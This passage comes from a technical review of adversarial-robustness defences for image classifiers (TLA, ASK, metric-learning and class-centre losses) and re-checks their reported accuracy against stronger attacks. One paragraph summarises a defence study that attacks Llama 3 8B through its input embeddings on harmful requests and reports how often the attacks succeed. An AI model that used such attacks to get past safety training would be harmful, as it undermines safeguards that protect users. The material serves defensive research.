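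On CIFAR-10, $\lambda_1$ is 2, $\lambda_2$ is 0.001 and the margin $m$ is 0.03. This margin is fairly easy to satisfy. If the anchor's features are at 20° to the positive's, their distance is 0.060, and the triplet loss is zero once the negative's features are at least 24.5° from the anchor's. On CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, Mao and colleagues also add another triplet term with the same anchor and negative but a different positive.

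PGD creates the anchor by maximising only the cross-entropy. Mao and colleagues left the triplet loss out of this search because including it would be inefficient. The anchor is therefore an image with high cross-entropy, but not necessarily the one with the worst feature distances. Training would not include a change that moved the features closer to a wrong-class neighbour but raised the cross-entropy less.

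### Choosing the anchor and the negative

The anchor is the only member of a triplet that appears in both distances. When the adversarial example is the anchor, training pulls its features towards the right class and pushes them away from the wrong one. If it were the positive instead, training would pull it towards the clean anchor, but no term would push it away from the negative. Mao and colleagues add that adversarial examples tend to lie closer to the boundary between the classes, so their gradients should be more useful.

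TLA chooses each negative by searching a random subset of the training data, 500 images on CIFAR-10, for the wrong-class image closest to the adversarial anchor. Searching the whole training set at every step would be slow, and a random negative usually provides no useful training signal, as in ordinary triplet training.

Mao and colleagues tested both choices on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation limit of 8/255. They also compared TLA with adversarial logit pairing, which adds a penalty to adversarial training when an image and its adversarial version get different class scores. In the last column, PGD starts from 20 random points within the limit, and an image counts as correct only if all 20 attempts fail.

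| Training | Clean accuracy | PGD, one start | PGD, 20 starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 87.14% | 45.72% | 45.21% |
| Adversarial logit pairing | 89.79% | 48.50% | 45.98% |
| TLA, random negative | 81.02% | 49.94% | 45.55% |
| TLA, clean anchor and adversarial positive | 86.19% | 49.70% | 49.15% |
| TLA | 86.21% | 51.59% | 50.03% |

With random negatives, the network loses five points of clean accuracy, and its advantage over adversarial training nearly disappears under 20 starts. On CIFAR-10, the method seems to work because it uses a close negative. On MNIST the choice hardly matters, with 96.79% for the nearest negative and 96.73% for a random one.

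The case for the adversarial anchor is weaker. It gains 0.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.2 on MNIST, and on Tiny ImageNet the clean anchor is ahead by 0.03. The CIFAR-10 gain may well be noise, judging by the experiment on how many images to search for the negative:

| Images searched | Clean accuracy | PGD, one start | Seconds per training step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81.02% | 49.94% | 1.8 |
| 250 | 86.38% | 50.71% | 2.3 |
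| 500 | 88.32% | 50.46% | 2.7 |
| 1,000 | 86.71% | 51.22% | 3.6 |
| 2,000 | 87.45% | 50.20% | 6.0 |

Mao and colleagues conclude that robustness peaks at 500 to 1,000 images and that even harder negatives reduce it. But the TLA network in the main comparison also searched 500 images, and its accuracy was 51.59% under the same attack and 86.21% on clean images. Two results for the same setting thus differ by 1.1 points under attack and 2.1 points on clean images. Accuracy under attack varies by only 1.0 point between 250 and 2,000 images, so these runs can't locate a peak. They do suggest that 250 images are enough, with less than half the compute needed for 2,000.

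The other settings matter even less. On MNIST, Mao and colleagues varied the weight of the triplet loss from 0.025 to 4, and accuracy under PGD stayed between 96.3% and 97.0%, compared with 94.8% without the triplet loss. Setting the margin to zero gave 96.6%. Applying the loss to an earlier layer or to the class scores gave 96.1% to 96.5%, compared with 96.7% for the penultimate layer.

### How much robust accuracy it adds

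In the main CIFAR-10 comparison, which used a large network, TLA scored 4.8 points higher than adversarial training against an attack with 20 starts, and 4.1 points higher than logit pairing. Its clean accuracy was 0.9 points lower than that of adversarial training. On a small convolutional network, TLA's gains under PGD with one start were only 0.55 points over adversarial training (35.38% against 34.83%) and 0.06 points over logit pairing.

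The gain on Tiny ImageNet is also small. Accuracy under the 20-start attack rose from 19.25% with adversarial training to 20.47% with TLA, while clean accuracy fell from 44.77% to 40.89%. Mao and colleagues started TLA from the adversarially trained network and trained it further, so part of the 1.2-point gain could come from the extra training.

The original AutoAttack evaluation of published defences included the CIFAR-10 network, which Mao's group supplied. Its robust accuracy fell to 47.41%, 2.6 points below the figure in the TLA paper. The table compares it with the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues. That network has the same clean accuracy as the TLA paper's baseline and is probably the same network.

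| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Adversarial training | TLA | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with 20 starts, in the TLA paper | 45.21% | 50.03% | 4.8 |
| AutoAttack's PGD on cross-entropy | 44.75% | 49.65% | 4.9 |
| AutoAttack's PGD on differences between class scores | 44.28% | 47.44% | 3.2 |
| AutoAttack's random search | 53.10% | 56.98% | 3.9 |
| All four AutoAttack attacks | 44.04% | 47.41% | 3.4 |

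In these tests, TLA keeps about 70% of its claimed advantage over its baseline. The cross-entropy attack alone reproduces the paper's difference almost exactly, but the attack with the other loss hurts TLA more than the baseline. The original test therefore overstated the benefit somewhat, because all of its PGD runs used cross-entropy. Random search was much less effective than the gradient attacks on both networks, so there is no sign here of the gradient masking that undermined other defences.

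The 3.4-point difference is real for these two networks, but it is harder to attribute to the triplet loss in general. In the same AutoAttack evaluation, a ResNet-50 from a public software library scored 49.25% with plain adversarial training. Changing the architecture and training details of plain adversarial training can therefore matter more than adding the triplet loss.

### The neighbour vote and the detector

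AutoAttack doesn't test a neighbour vote, but Mao and colleagues also ran a kNN classifier with k = 50 on the penultimate features:

| kNN accuracy | MNIST, attacked | CIFAR-10, attacked | CIFAR-10, clean | Tiny ImageNet, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 93.01% | 47.46% | 87.06% | 20.20% |
| Adversarial logit pairing | 95.20% | 48.85% | 89.63% | 20.33% |
| TLA | 96.98% | 51.74% | 86.29% | 20.72% |

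The paper describes no attack on the kNN vote. As far as it shows, the attacks target the class scores, and the kNN classifier is then tested on the resulting images. The 51.74% is therefore an upper bound on accuracy against an adaptive attacker, and the true accuracy could be much lower.

This test is probably less misleading than it would be on an early layer. The class scores are a linear function of the penultimate features, so an attack on the scores has to move the same features that the neighbour search uses. This may be why the TLA network's vote and its own output have nearly the same accuracy under attack, at 51.7% and 51.6%. But an attack aimed at the vote could still lower its accuracy further, as one did on Sitawarin and Wagner's ordinary CIFAR-10 network. Nobody seems to have run such an attack on a TLA network.

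Mao and colleagues also tested the detection of adversarial images. They fitted a Gaussian distribution to each class's features, using half clean and half adversarial images. An image's confidence is its density under the best-fitting class's Gaussian, and the detector rejects images with low confidence. They report the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a random clean image gets a higher confidence than a random misclassified adversarial one. TLA raised this by up to 6.45 percentage points over the other adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10, 3.69 on MNIST and 1.37 on Tiny ImageNet.

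The CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet tests let adversarial images change each pixel by up to 25/255, about three times the limit in training. On CIFAR-10, the larger limit makes TLA's adversarial images easier to recognise as adversarial. Their distance from the wrong class is 1.39 times the distances within it at 25/255, but only 1.09 times at 8/255. The reported AUC doesn't cover an attacker who has the 25/255 limit but stops once the image is misclassified and still close to the wrong class.

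The detection result also doesn't cover an attacker who targets the detector. A Gaussian density varies smoothly with the features, so gradient descent can raise the density of a wrong class directly, without the workarounds that a neighbour vote requires. Mao and colleagues don't describe an attack of this kind on either the detector or the vote. Their result shows only that ordinary PGD attacks are easier to detect from TLA's features.

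### Attacking and training the distance itself

*Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Deep Metric Learning* (Panum, Wang and colleagues, 2021) studies networks that output a feature vector of length 1 instead of class scores. Each input takes the label of the nearest stored example. Product search and face recognition work this way because they have to handle classes that were absent from training. An attacker therefore has to target the distances between feature vectors.

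Their attack uses PGD on the same loss that trained the network. It takes an image and its nearest same-class example, then changes the image to increase the distance between the two. For adversarial training they put a similar search inside the triplet loss:

$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} \; \max\big(0,\; d(x_a,\, x_p + \delta) - d(x_a, x_n) + m\big)$$

where $d$ is the straight-line distance between features. They do the same for the contrastive loss, which works on pairs. It pulls same-class pairs together and pushes different-class pairs apart up to a margin. To save time, training uses a single gradient step from a random start.

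Panum and colleagues alter the positive, whereas TLA alters the anchor. They do this to leave the distances to negatives unchanged, because training can become unstable when those distances are very small. TLA's variant with a clean anchor also alters the positive, but its adversarial examples are generated using the cross-entropy loss.

They trained ResNet-50 networks on photographs of birds (CUB200-2011), cars (CARS196) and products from eBay listings (SOP), with half of each set's classes held out for testing. They also used screenshots of genuine and phishing websites (VisualPhish). The table shows the accuracy of the nearest-neighbour label, averaged over five runs, with five PGD steps at an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 0.01.

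| Data set and loss | Ordinary, clean | Ordinary, attacked | Adversarially trained, clean | Adversarially trained, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, contrastive | 59.1% | 3.9% | 58.2% | 20.3% |
| Birds, triplet | 59.3% | 4.0% | 53.4% | 16.9% |
| Cars, contrastive | 74.0% | 1.4% | 72.1% | 35.7% |
| Cars, triplet | 74.0% | 0.7% | 71.9% | 36.2% |
| Products, contrastive | 71.8% | 0.7% | 66.7% | 53.6% |
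| Products, triplet | 69.6% | 0.2% | 64.0% | 39.3% |
| Websites, contrastive | 78.2% | 35.7% | 76.8% | 56.7% |
| Websites, triplet | 81.9% | 20.8% | 79.1% | 54.7% |

Ordinary training with a triplet or contrastive loss gives almost no robustness on the photographs, even though these losses depend only on distances. Including adversarial examples in the loss improves robustness a great deal but lowers clean accuracy by one to six points. Under attack, the triplet loss is 14 points worse than the simpler contrastive loss on the product photographs and about equal on the cars.

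These results fit the problem better than TLA's kNN test, because the attack changes the distances that decide the label. But the attack still doesn't use everything an attacker knows. It pushes the image away from one same-class example but not towards any wrong-class example, so the image may end up nearest to another member of its own class. It also takes only five steps. Panum and colleagues also tried an $\ell_2$ limit, under which a version of the Carlini–Wagner attack was weaker than PGD, but that is little evidence about stronger attacks on the search. The last column is again an upper bound.

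Panum and colleagues expected adversarial training to work by lowering the network's Lipschitz constant $L$. They prove a version of the guarantee that an image is safe up to $m/(2L)$, where $m$ is now the feature margin. Their evidence for the mechanism is a synthetic example with two classes and two-dimensional features, in which an attack moves the adversarially trained network's features much less. They don't estimate $L$ for the networks trained on photographs. They also propose penalising the largest distance an image's own features can move within the limit, which would directly target the network's sensitivity, but their reported experiments alter the positives instead.

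### Triplets of hidden states in language models

*Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning* (Simko, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2025) also uses a triplet loss for robustness, but with different triplets from TLA's and no neighbour search. The method retrains a language model so that its hidden states for harmful text move away from those of the original model and towards the average harmful state in the batch. Hidden states for harmless text must stay close to the original ones and away from that average. An optional version trains an attack module inside the network to find harmful states that are harder to recognise. Simko and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B on 41 harmful requests with an attack that changes the model's input vectors directly, and kept the worst of six attempts for each. As measured by the StrongREJECT classifier, the attack succeeded on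 12 requests against an earlier defence called circuit breakers, on 5 against the triplet loss and on 2 when training included the attack module. With the HarmBench classifier the counts were 37, 27 and 31, so the module helped only by StrongREJECT's measure. HarmBench tends to count an answer that starts out harmful even if the rest is nonsense.

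## Adversarial training against the neighbour search

TLA's training attack chooses pixel changes to maximise the cross-entropy, not the damage to an image's neighbours. In *ASK*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021) built a training method around an attack that targets the neighbours. (The lead author is Ren Wang, not the Wang of ARML.) The attack alters images to raise the ASK (Adversarial Soft k-Nearest Neighbor) loss, and training then adjusts the weights to lower that loss on the altered images.

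The classifier under attack is deep kNN without the credibility score. At each selected layer, it uses the five nearest stored images to assign each class a share of the vote. It then predicts the class with the largest total across those layers.

### A soft loss with an altered query

Take an image $x$ of class $y$ and its altered version $x' = x + \delta$. At a chosen layer, the loss is

$$\ell_{\text{ASK}}(x') = -\log \frac{S_y}{S_y + \sum_{c \neq y} S_c}, \qquad S_c = \sum_{z \in X_c} e^{A(x', z)}$$

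where $X_c$ is a reference set of $K$ unaltered training images from class $c$. The similarity $A$ is the cosine between the two feature vectors divided by a temperature $\tau$, or alternatively minus their distance divided by $\tau$. (The paper prints the cosine with a minus sign. This is presumably a misprint, because lowering the loss would then push images away from their own class.)

The fraction is again the soft nearest-neighbour probability. The soft nearest-neighbour loss compares the examples in a batch with one another, but ASK compares an altered image with unaltered ones, so the ASK loss depends on how far an attacker can move the features.

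In the earlier two-point example, A is at 0, B is at 1, and a feature jumps from 0 to 10 between inputs of 0.1 and 0.2. With the distance version of $A$ and $\tau = 0.1$, the loss for the unaltered A is 0.00005 on the raw input and practically zero on the jump feature, so ordinary training would slightly favour the jump feature. If an attacker can move the input by 0.2, the loss at A becomes 0.0025 on the raw input and 100 on the jump feature. Training on altered inputs would therefore strongly favour the raw input, which is the safer feature for A.

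ASK also draws the same number of reference images from every class, so every image has reference images from its own class. The temperature is fixed during training, and with cosine similarity the scale of the features doesn't matter.

Frosst and colleagues applied the soft loss to every hidden layer, but ASK applies its loss only to selected ones. The networks in the experiments have five blocks of convolutional layers, and Wang and colleagues concentrate on blocks 3 and 4, where the vote was most robust. The first two blocks had not learned good enough features, and block 5 was about as fragile as the output. *Deep Adversarially-Enhanced k-Nearest Neighbors* (2021) also reports that the vote's accuracy under attack drops sharply in deeper layers, and addresses this by running the search on an adversarially trained network.

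### The attack on the vote

For the attack, Wang and colleagues change $S_c$ slightly by averaging the similarities within each reference set before taking the exponential, instead of adding up the exponentials. Suppose there are two classes with two reference images each, and $\tau = 0.1$. The altered image has cosines of 0.9 and 0.5 with its own class, and 0.7 and 0.7 with the other. Adding exponentials gives the right class a probability of 0.79, because the reference image with cosine 0.9 dominates the sum. Yet a vote with k = 3 picks the wrong class, two to one. Averaging first gives a probability of 0.5, which is closer to the vote's result.

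The attack then works like PGD. It starts from a random point within the limit and takes 20 steps that raise the loss. Its reference images are the ones in each class nearest to the unaltered image, and they stay fixed as the image changes. The attacker knows the network's weights, the similarity measure and the stored images, and usually also the voting layers and k.

### One training step

Training minimises

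$$\sum_i \mathrm{CE}\big(f(x_i^{\text{out}}), y_i\big) + \lambda\, \ell_{\text{ASK}}\big(x_i^{\text{nn}}\big)$$

with $\lambda = 1$ and $\tau = 0.1$. For each batch, the procedure is as follows:

1. PGD alters every image to raise the cross-entropy. This gives $x^{\text{out}}$, an attack on the network's output.
2. A similar search alters every image to raise the ASK loss at block 4. This gives $x^{\text{nn}}$, an attack on the neighbours.
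3. The weights change so as to lower the cross-entropy on the first set of images and the ASK loss on the second.

With $\lambda = 0$, this is ordinary adversarial training. The ASK term directly affects only the weights up to block 4. Wang and colleagues found that applying the term to block 3 left block 4 unprotected, while applying it to block 4 protected both blocks, probably because the features of block 4 are computed from those of block 3.

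Searching the full training set for neighbours at every step would be slow, so training uses a sample of reference images with a fixed number from each class. This makes the training attack weaker than the test attack. Wang and colleagues compared random and nearest wrong-class references in an attack on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. The vote's accuracy at block 4 was 39.2% with random references and 36.7% with the nearest ones. At block 3, it was 46.4% and 35.1%. TLA also gained from close negatives on CIFAR-10, so ASK might do better if trained with closer wrong-class references, though Wang and colleagues did not try this.

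### The mutual-information bound

Wang and colleagues support the loss with a theorem about mutual information, which measures how much one random quantity reveals about another and is zero if the two are independent. For $C$ classes, they state that

$$I(X_y;\, x') \;\ge\; \log(C-1) - \ell_{\text{ASK}}$$

so a low loss means that the altered image still reveals a lot about the neighbours of the original.

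The proof follows a known argument for InfoNCE, a loss from unsupervised learning. Suppose that someone has to match $x'$ with one of $C$ reference sets. One set comes from the distribution $p(X \mid x')$ of sets that belong with $x'$, and the other $C - 1$ come from the overall distribution $p(X)$. The loss is then the usual logarithmic penalty for the guess, and the best possible score for a set is the ratio $p(X \mid x')/p(X)$. With that score, the loss becomes

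$$\mathbb{E}\,\log\Big(1 + \frac{p(X_y)}{p(X_y \mid x')} \sum_{c \neq y} \frac{p(X_c \mid x')}{p(X_c)}\Big)$$

Each ratio in the sum averages 1, so the argument replaces the sum with $C - 1$. Dropping the 1 in front can only make the expression smaller, and leaves $\log(C-1) - I(X_y; x')$. No network can have a lower loss than the best score gives, so rearranging gives the bound.

The bound guarantees at most $\log(C-1)$, which is 2.20 for ten classes. For two classes that maximum is zero, and the theorem only shows that mutual information is at least some negative number, which is always true. The proof also draws the wrong-class sets from the overall distribution, whereas ASK draws them only from the wrong classes.

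More importantly, the theorem doesn't limit the number of classification errors. An attack could give every truck the features of a bird and every bird the features of a truck. The class of the original neighbours could still be determined perfectly from the altered images, so the mutual information would remain high, but the vote would be wrong every time. The theorem also doesn't show that the attack destroys information, because raising the loss only lowers a lower bound on the mutual information, which may itself stay the same. The evidence for ASK therefore has to come from the experiments.

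### Accuracy of the vote under the new attack

Wang and colleagues compared three ways of training a VGG16 network on CIFAR-10: adversarial training, adversarial training with the soft nearest-neighbour loss at block 4, and ASK at block 4. They did the same with a ResNet18 network on Imagenette, which consists of ten ImageNet classes, at 128 × 128 pixels. The table gives the accuracy of the vote under their own attack at a limit of 8/255.

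| Data set and voting blocks | Adversarial training | With soft nearest-neighbour loss | ASK |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, block 3 | 35.1% | 38.3% | 42.7% |
| CIFAR-10, block 4 | 36.7% | 41.7% | 43.6% |
| CIFAR-10, blocks 3 and 4 | 41.0% | 41.9% | 45.9% |
| Imagenette, block 3 | 34.4% | 32.1% | 37.9% |
| Imagenette, block 4 | 26.7% | 30.3% | 30.6% |
| Imagenette, blocks 3 and 4 | 34.5% | 34.1% | 35.8% |

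ASK ranks first in every row. But at block 4, where both extra losses apply, the soft nearest-neighbour loss alone provides 5.0 of the 6.9 points that ASK gains on CIFAR-10, and 3.6 of the 3.9 points on Imagenette. ASK's advantage over the soft loss is larger at block 3.

The paper gives confidence intervals of about ±0.2 points from ten trials. These probably don't cover the variation between training runs, because the adversarially trained baseline seems to be a single network reused in several experiments. Retraining can easily change these results by a point, as TLA's two results for the same setting suggest. The 6.9-point difference is therefore convincing, the 1.9-point difference between ASK and the soft loss is less so, and the 0.3-point difference on Imagenette is too small to be evidence of a real effect.

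### Older attacks and the network's own output

The three CIFAR-10 networks were also tested against two older attacks on the vote. One, AdvKnn, trains a small neural network to imitate the vote and follows that network's gradients. The other is Sitawarin and Wagner's attack on deep kNN. The last row shows PGD on the class scores, without any neighbour search.

| CIFAR-10 at 8/255, vote at block 4 | Adversarial training | With soft nearest-neighbour loss | ASK |
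|---|---|---|---|
| ASK attack | 36.7% | 41.7% | 43.6% |
| AdvKnn | 50.5% | 41.2% | 53.4% |
| Sitawarin and Wagner's attack | 50.8% | 65.3% | 68.1% |
| PGD on the network's output | 31.7% | 30.9% | 40.4% |

Under AdvKnn, the network with the soft nearest-neighbour loss does over nine points worse than plain adversarial training. But a real attacker would choose the most effective attack against each network. The vote's lowest accuracy across the three attacks is 36.7% for adversarial training, 41.2% with the soft loss and 43.6% for ASK, so ASK still ranks first and the soft loss second. An attacker who tried all three attacks on every image would push each figure lower.

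In the same row, AdvKnn is slightly stronger than the ASK attack on the soft-loss network, although it is nearly 14 points weaker on the plain network. An attack's strength evidently depends on how the features were trained, and the ASK attack is not the strongest for every network.

The two extra losses differ more clearly in their effect on the output's accuracy. On CIFAR-10, ASK raises accuracy under PGD by 8.7 points, though its extra term does not act directly on the class scores, while the soft loss lowers it by 0.8 points. Both losses help on Imagenette, where accuracy under attack rises from 19.6% with adversarial training alone to 23.1% with the soft loss and 29.9% with ASK.

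### What the comparison isolates

The first two columns differ only in whether training includes a soft nearest-neighbour term, so comparing them directly tests whether the term adds anything to adversarial training. In these results, it improves the vote at the layer where it is applied, but does little for the output on CIFAR-10 and has mixed effects at other layers.

Neither the preprint nor the published version, *ASK Adversarial Soft k Nearest Neighbor Attack and Defense* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2022), gives the sign or weight of that term, so it is unclear whether training raised the soft loss to mix the classes or lowered it to separate them. Wang and colleagues introduce the term as a regulariser that improves features and generalisation, which is how Frosst and colleagues used the mixing version. The results suggest separation, since 65.3% accuracy for a vote under attack would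 be surprising in a layer trained to mix its classes. But this is a guess, and the experiment can't be used as evidence for either sign until someone confirms which one was used.

The third column differs from the second in several ways. ASK uses altered queries, balanced reference sets and a fixed temperature, and it trains on a second set of adversarial examples. Any of these might explain the remaining gain. The comparison does not include an ASK loss on the images that PGD had already altered to raise the cross-entropy. If that did as well, attacking the neighbours during training would be unnecessary.

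Wang and colleagues also replaced the cross-entropy part of the objective with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that penalises a network for giving different outputs to an image and its altered version. At 8/255, adding ASK to TRADES raised the vote's accuracy from 37.6% to 38.3% at block 3, from 30.6% to 36.9% at block 4, and from 33.1% to 40.1% with both blocks. The benefit at block 4 therefore doesn't depend on one particular form of adversarial training.

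A second complication is that the plain adversarially trained network was trained on changes of up to 4/255 on CIFAR-10 and 2/255 on Imagenette, while the main tests allow 8/255. Training at the test limit would probably have raised the baseline's 31.7% under PGD, since Mądry and colleagues reached 45.8% that way with a different network. The paper doesn't give separate training limits for the other two networks. If they were also trained at 4/255, the comparison is fair but concerns attacks twice as large as those in training. If they were trained at a larger limit, part of their gain comes from that limit rather than from the use of neighbours. ASK's output is also ahead at a test limit of 4/255, with 65.9% against 58.3%, so its advantage isn't confined to attacks beyond the baseline's training limit.

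Clean accuracy would help to resolve this, because training at a larger limit usually lowers it. Wang and colleagues write that ASK causes no appreciable loss of clean accuracy, but their tables contain no clean figures for the three networks. ASK's vote on blocks 3 and 4 is 72.0% accurate under Sitawarin and Wagner's attack, so its clean accuracy is presumably at least that high, but it could be above or below the baseline's.

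### How far to trust the attack

The defence's designers produced all these figures, and most of the lowest ones come from their own attack. Evaluations of this kind have often proved unreliable. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented thirteen published defences whose designers had already tried to test them with adaptive attacks.

Wang and colleagues tested the attack with more steps and with a wrong value of k. Raising the number of steps from 20 to 100 lowered the vote's accuracy only from 43.6% to 42.9% for the ASK network and from 36.7% to 36.0% for the baseline. The attack also works without the exact k, though less well. Against a vote on blocks 3 and 4 with k = 75, accuracy was 40.8% when the attack assumed 75 neighbours and 46.8% when it assumed 15.

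Hiding the voting layer doesn't help the defender much, because an attacker who doesn't know the layer can attack several. With the vote at block 4, attacking only block 3 leaves the adversarially trained baseline at 55.2% accuracy, but attacking both blocks leaves it at 37.1%, almost as low as the 36.7% from attacking block 4 alone.

Other results suggest that the attack misses errors. On Imagenette, with the distance version of the loss, the baseline's vote at block 3 was 35.9% accurate under the standard attack but 29.4% accurate under a version that pushes each image towards one chosen wrong class. This 6.5-point difference is larger than ASK's 3.5-point gain at the same block.

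The attack also looks weak on raw MNIST pixels. With k = 5 and a limit of 60/255 per pixel, it lowered accuracy from 95.5% to 70.5%. Yet *Provably Robust Metric Learning* found by exact calculation that a 1-NN classifier on raw pixels misclassifies 52.1% of the test images under some change of $\ell_2$ length 1.5. A change of that length satisfies the 60/255 limit if it is spread evenly over 41 or more of the 784 pixels. The 70.5% figure therefore probably overstates accuracy under the strongest attack, though the comparison doesn't prove this because the two limits allow different changes and k differs.

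One likely reason is that the attack keeps its original reference images. The stronger attack in *Minimum-Norm Adversarial Examples on KNN and KNN-Based Models* does not, but Wang and colleagues did not include it in their comparison. An obvious next test would be to run that attack on all three networks, with several target classes for each image. Until then, the 43.6% and the baseline's 36.7% are upper bounds, and the gap between them could shrink or grow.

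### Which images survive

Wang and colleagues also compared the images on which the attack failed with those on which it succeeded. In a vote with k = 50 on the unaltered images, all the neighbours were from the correct class for 86.9% of the images on which the attack failed and 22.9% of those on which it succeeded. The average similarity to the closest class exceeded that to the second-closest by 0.156 for the first group and 0.052 for the second.

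This fits the bound $m/(2L)$, but it doesn't show that training for wider margins would make a network more robust. A defender could still use the neighbours to estimate which predictions are fragile. However, this test used the neighbours of the unaltered image, and a defender who receives an altered image doesn't see the original.

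## Pulling each class towards a centre

ASK and TLA compare each altered image with selected training images, and selecting them takes time and can affect the results. A faster approach gives each class a centre, a point in feature space that stands for the whole class. Training pulls each image's features towards the centre of its class, and a new image gets the label of the nearest centre. On CIFAR-10, classifying an image then takes ten comparisons instead of 50,000.

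Centres also make the decision easier to attack with gradients. The squared distance from the features $f$ to a centre $\mu_i$ is

$$\|f - \mu_i\|^2 = \|f\|^2 - 2\,f \cdot \mu_i + \|\mu_i\|^2$$

The $\|f\|^2$ term in the squared distance is the same for every class, so the nearest centre is the one with the largest value of $2\,f \cdot \mu_i - \|\mu_i\|^2$. This is a linear function of the features, like the class scores from an ordinary last layer. An attacker can therefore follow its gradient without the workarounds required for a neighbour vote, and AutoAttack can test the classifier directly.

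### Centres that the network learns

Mustafa, Khan and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Defense by Restricting the Hidden Space of Deep Neural Networks*, train the centres together with the network's weights. For an image with features $f$ and class $y$, and with $k$ classes in all, their prototype conformity loss is

$$\|f - \mu_y\| - \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j \neq y}\Big(\|f - \mu_j\| + \|\mu_y - \mu_j\|\Big)$$

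The first term pulls the image towards its own centre. The sum pushes the image away from the other centres and the centres away from one another. Mustafa and colleagues add this loss to cross-entropy at three depths of a 110-layer residual network. They found that the nearest-centre rule worked as well as the ordinary class scores, which they use in their main tests.

This loss has no lower limit. With two centres at 0 and 10 on a line, an image at 1 that belongs to the first class has a loss of 1 − (9 + 10) = −18. Multiplying every position by ten lowers the loss to −180 without making an attack any harder.

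Mustafa and colleagues argue that if an attacker can move features by at most $\lambda$, a margin of more than $2\lambda$ between the closest images of different classes guarantees robustness. This is the same reasoning as in the $m/(2L)$ bound, and it has the same gap, because the loss increases the margin but does nothing to keep $\lambda$ small.

In tests on CIFAR-10, with changes limited to 0.03 per pixel, PGD reduced an ordinary network's accuracy to 0.01%. The network with the prototype conformity loss kept 27.2% accuracy without any adversarial examples in training, and 46.7% when training included PGD examples. The loss seemed to help more when applied at more depths, since using it only near the output gave 13.6%.

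However, Mustafa and colleagues ran PGD for only ten steps, each a tenth of the limit. A pixel starting at its original value can reach the limit only if all ten steps go the same way, and one starting at an edge of the permitted range can't reach the other edge. They also tried an adaptive attack on the combined loss, which lowered the two figures only to 27.1% and 44.8%.

They also checked for three of the symptoms of gradient masking that Athalye and colleagues list, and found none. These checks can detect a misleading gradient, but all three can miss a search that stops too early.

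Another reason for doubt was that adding PGD examples to training raised clean accuracy from 90.5% to 91.9%. In Mądry and colleagues' experiments, adversarial training lowered it by about eight points. Perhaps the examples used in training were too weak to be hard for the network to classify.

### Centres fixed before training

Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness*, choose the centres in advance and never move them. Their Max-Mahalanobis centre (MMC) loss is simply

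$$\tfrac{1}{2}\|f - \mu_y\|^2$$

and it replaces cross-entropy entirely. The centres all lie at distance 10 from the origin, spread out so that the smallest angle between any two is as large as possible. Two centres would be opposite each other and three would form a triangle. With ten classes, every pair is 96° apart and separated by a distance of 14.9. The network assigns each image to the nearest centre.

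Fixing the centres prevents the feature inflation that the prototype conformity loss allows, because larger features no longer lower the loss. It also prevents the features from collapsing. The older centre loss recomputes each centre from the current features, so on its own it would shrink all the features and centres to zero.

Pang and colleagues start from evidence that robust training needs more data than ordinary training. They argue that crowding a class's features around one point gives each image more training examples nearby, and show that this density rises steeply as the loss falls. But Sitawarin and Wagner's results for the soft nearest-neighbour loss show that dense clusters do not necessarily protect against pixel changes.

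The MMC experiments used a 32-layer residual network on CIFAR-10, attacked at 8/255 with 50 steps of PGD adapted to the MMC loss. Without adversarial examples in training, MMC kept 24.8% accuracy, compared with 3.6% for cross-entropy and 4.3% for cross-entropy plus the centre loss. Random centres at the same distance from the origin gave 18.4%, so the even spacing seemed to help. With adversarial training, MMC reached 55.0%, only 1.1 points more than cross-entropy trained the same way.

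### What stronger attacks found

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on published versions of both defences. They took the prototype conformity network from the public release. The MMC network without adversarial training was a deeper version with 110 layers.

| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Clean accuracy | Claimed robust accuracy | PGD on cross-entropy | PGD on score differences | Random search | All four attacks |
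|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype conformity | 89.16% | 32.32% | 8.16% | 1.13% | 33.91% | 0.28% |
| MMC | 93.52% | 31.4% | 89.48% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% |
| MMC with adversarial training | 80.89% | 55.0% | 57.07% | 43.50% | 49.73% | 43.48% |

The claimed 32.32% matches neither of Mustafa and colleagues' main figures (27.2% and 46.7%), and the clean accuracy doesn't match either. It is therefore unclear whether this network was trained with adversarial examples, but either way almost none of its robustness is left.

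AutoAttack's version of PGD uses the same cross-entropy loss as the test of prototype conformity, but it takes 100 steps and adjusts their size. This attack alone lowers accuracy to 8.16%, so the loss was not the main problem with the test. Attacks that use differences between class scores remove most of the remaining accuracy.

Cross-entropy fails almost completely as an attack on MMC, leaving accuracy at 89.48%, because of the size of the class scores. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, found that the highest score was usually near 0 and the others near −200. This fits the geometry, since the squared distance between two centres is 222. Cross-entropy converts a score of −200 into a probability of about $10^{-87}$, which is so small that the usual number format rounds it to zero. The gradient then becomes exactly zero and PGD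 has no direction to follow. AutoAttack's other loss reduces accuracy to zero because it divides one difference between scores by another, so their scale cancels out.

Tramèr and colleagues first divided the class scores by a large constant, which lowered accuracy from 24% to 18%. They then ignored the scores and moved the features towards the centre $\mu_i$ of each wrong class $i$ in turn, by minimising $\|f(x') - \mu_i\|^2$. Accuracy fell below 0.5% at a limit of 0.031.

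Tramèr and colleagues write that the original paper contains no analysis of adaptive attacks, but Pang and colleagues do describe one such attack. Its targeted version minimises the same squared distance as Tramèr and colleagues' attack, apart from a factor of one half. The model still had 26.6% accuracy after 50 steps, so choosing a suitable loss was evidently not enough. The clearest difference is that Tramèr and colleagues tried every wrong class for every image, which may explain much of the gap between the two results.

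The untargeted version of Pang and colleagues' attack has a more basic flaw, because it only pushes features away from the correct centre. Suppose the correct centre is at 10 on a line, another centre is at −10, and an image's features lie at 10. Moving the features to −1 changes the label and gives a squared distance of 121 from the correct centre. Moving them to 30 gives a squared distance of 400 but leaves the label unchanged, so an attack that maximises this distance may move them to 30 instead. Tramèr and colleagues warn against such losses in general and recommend ones where a higher value always means a stronger attack.

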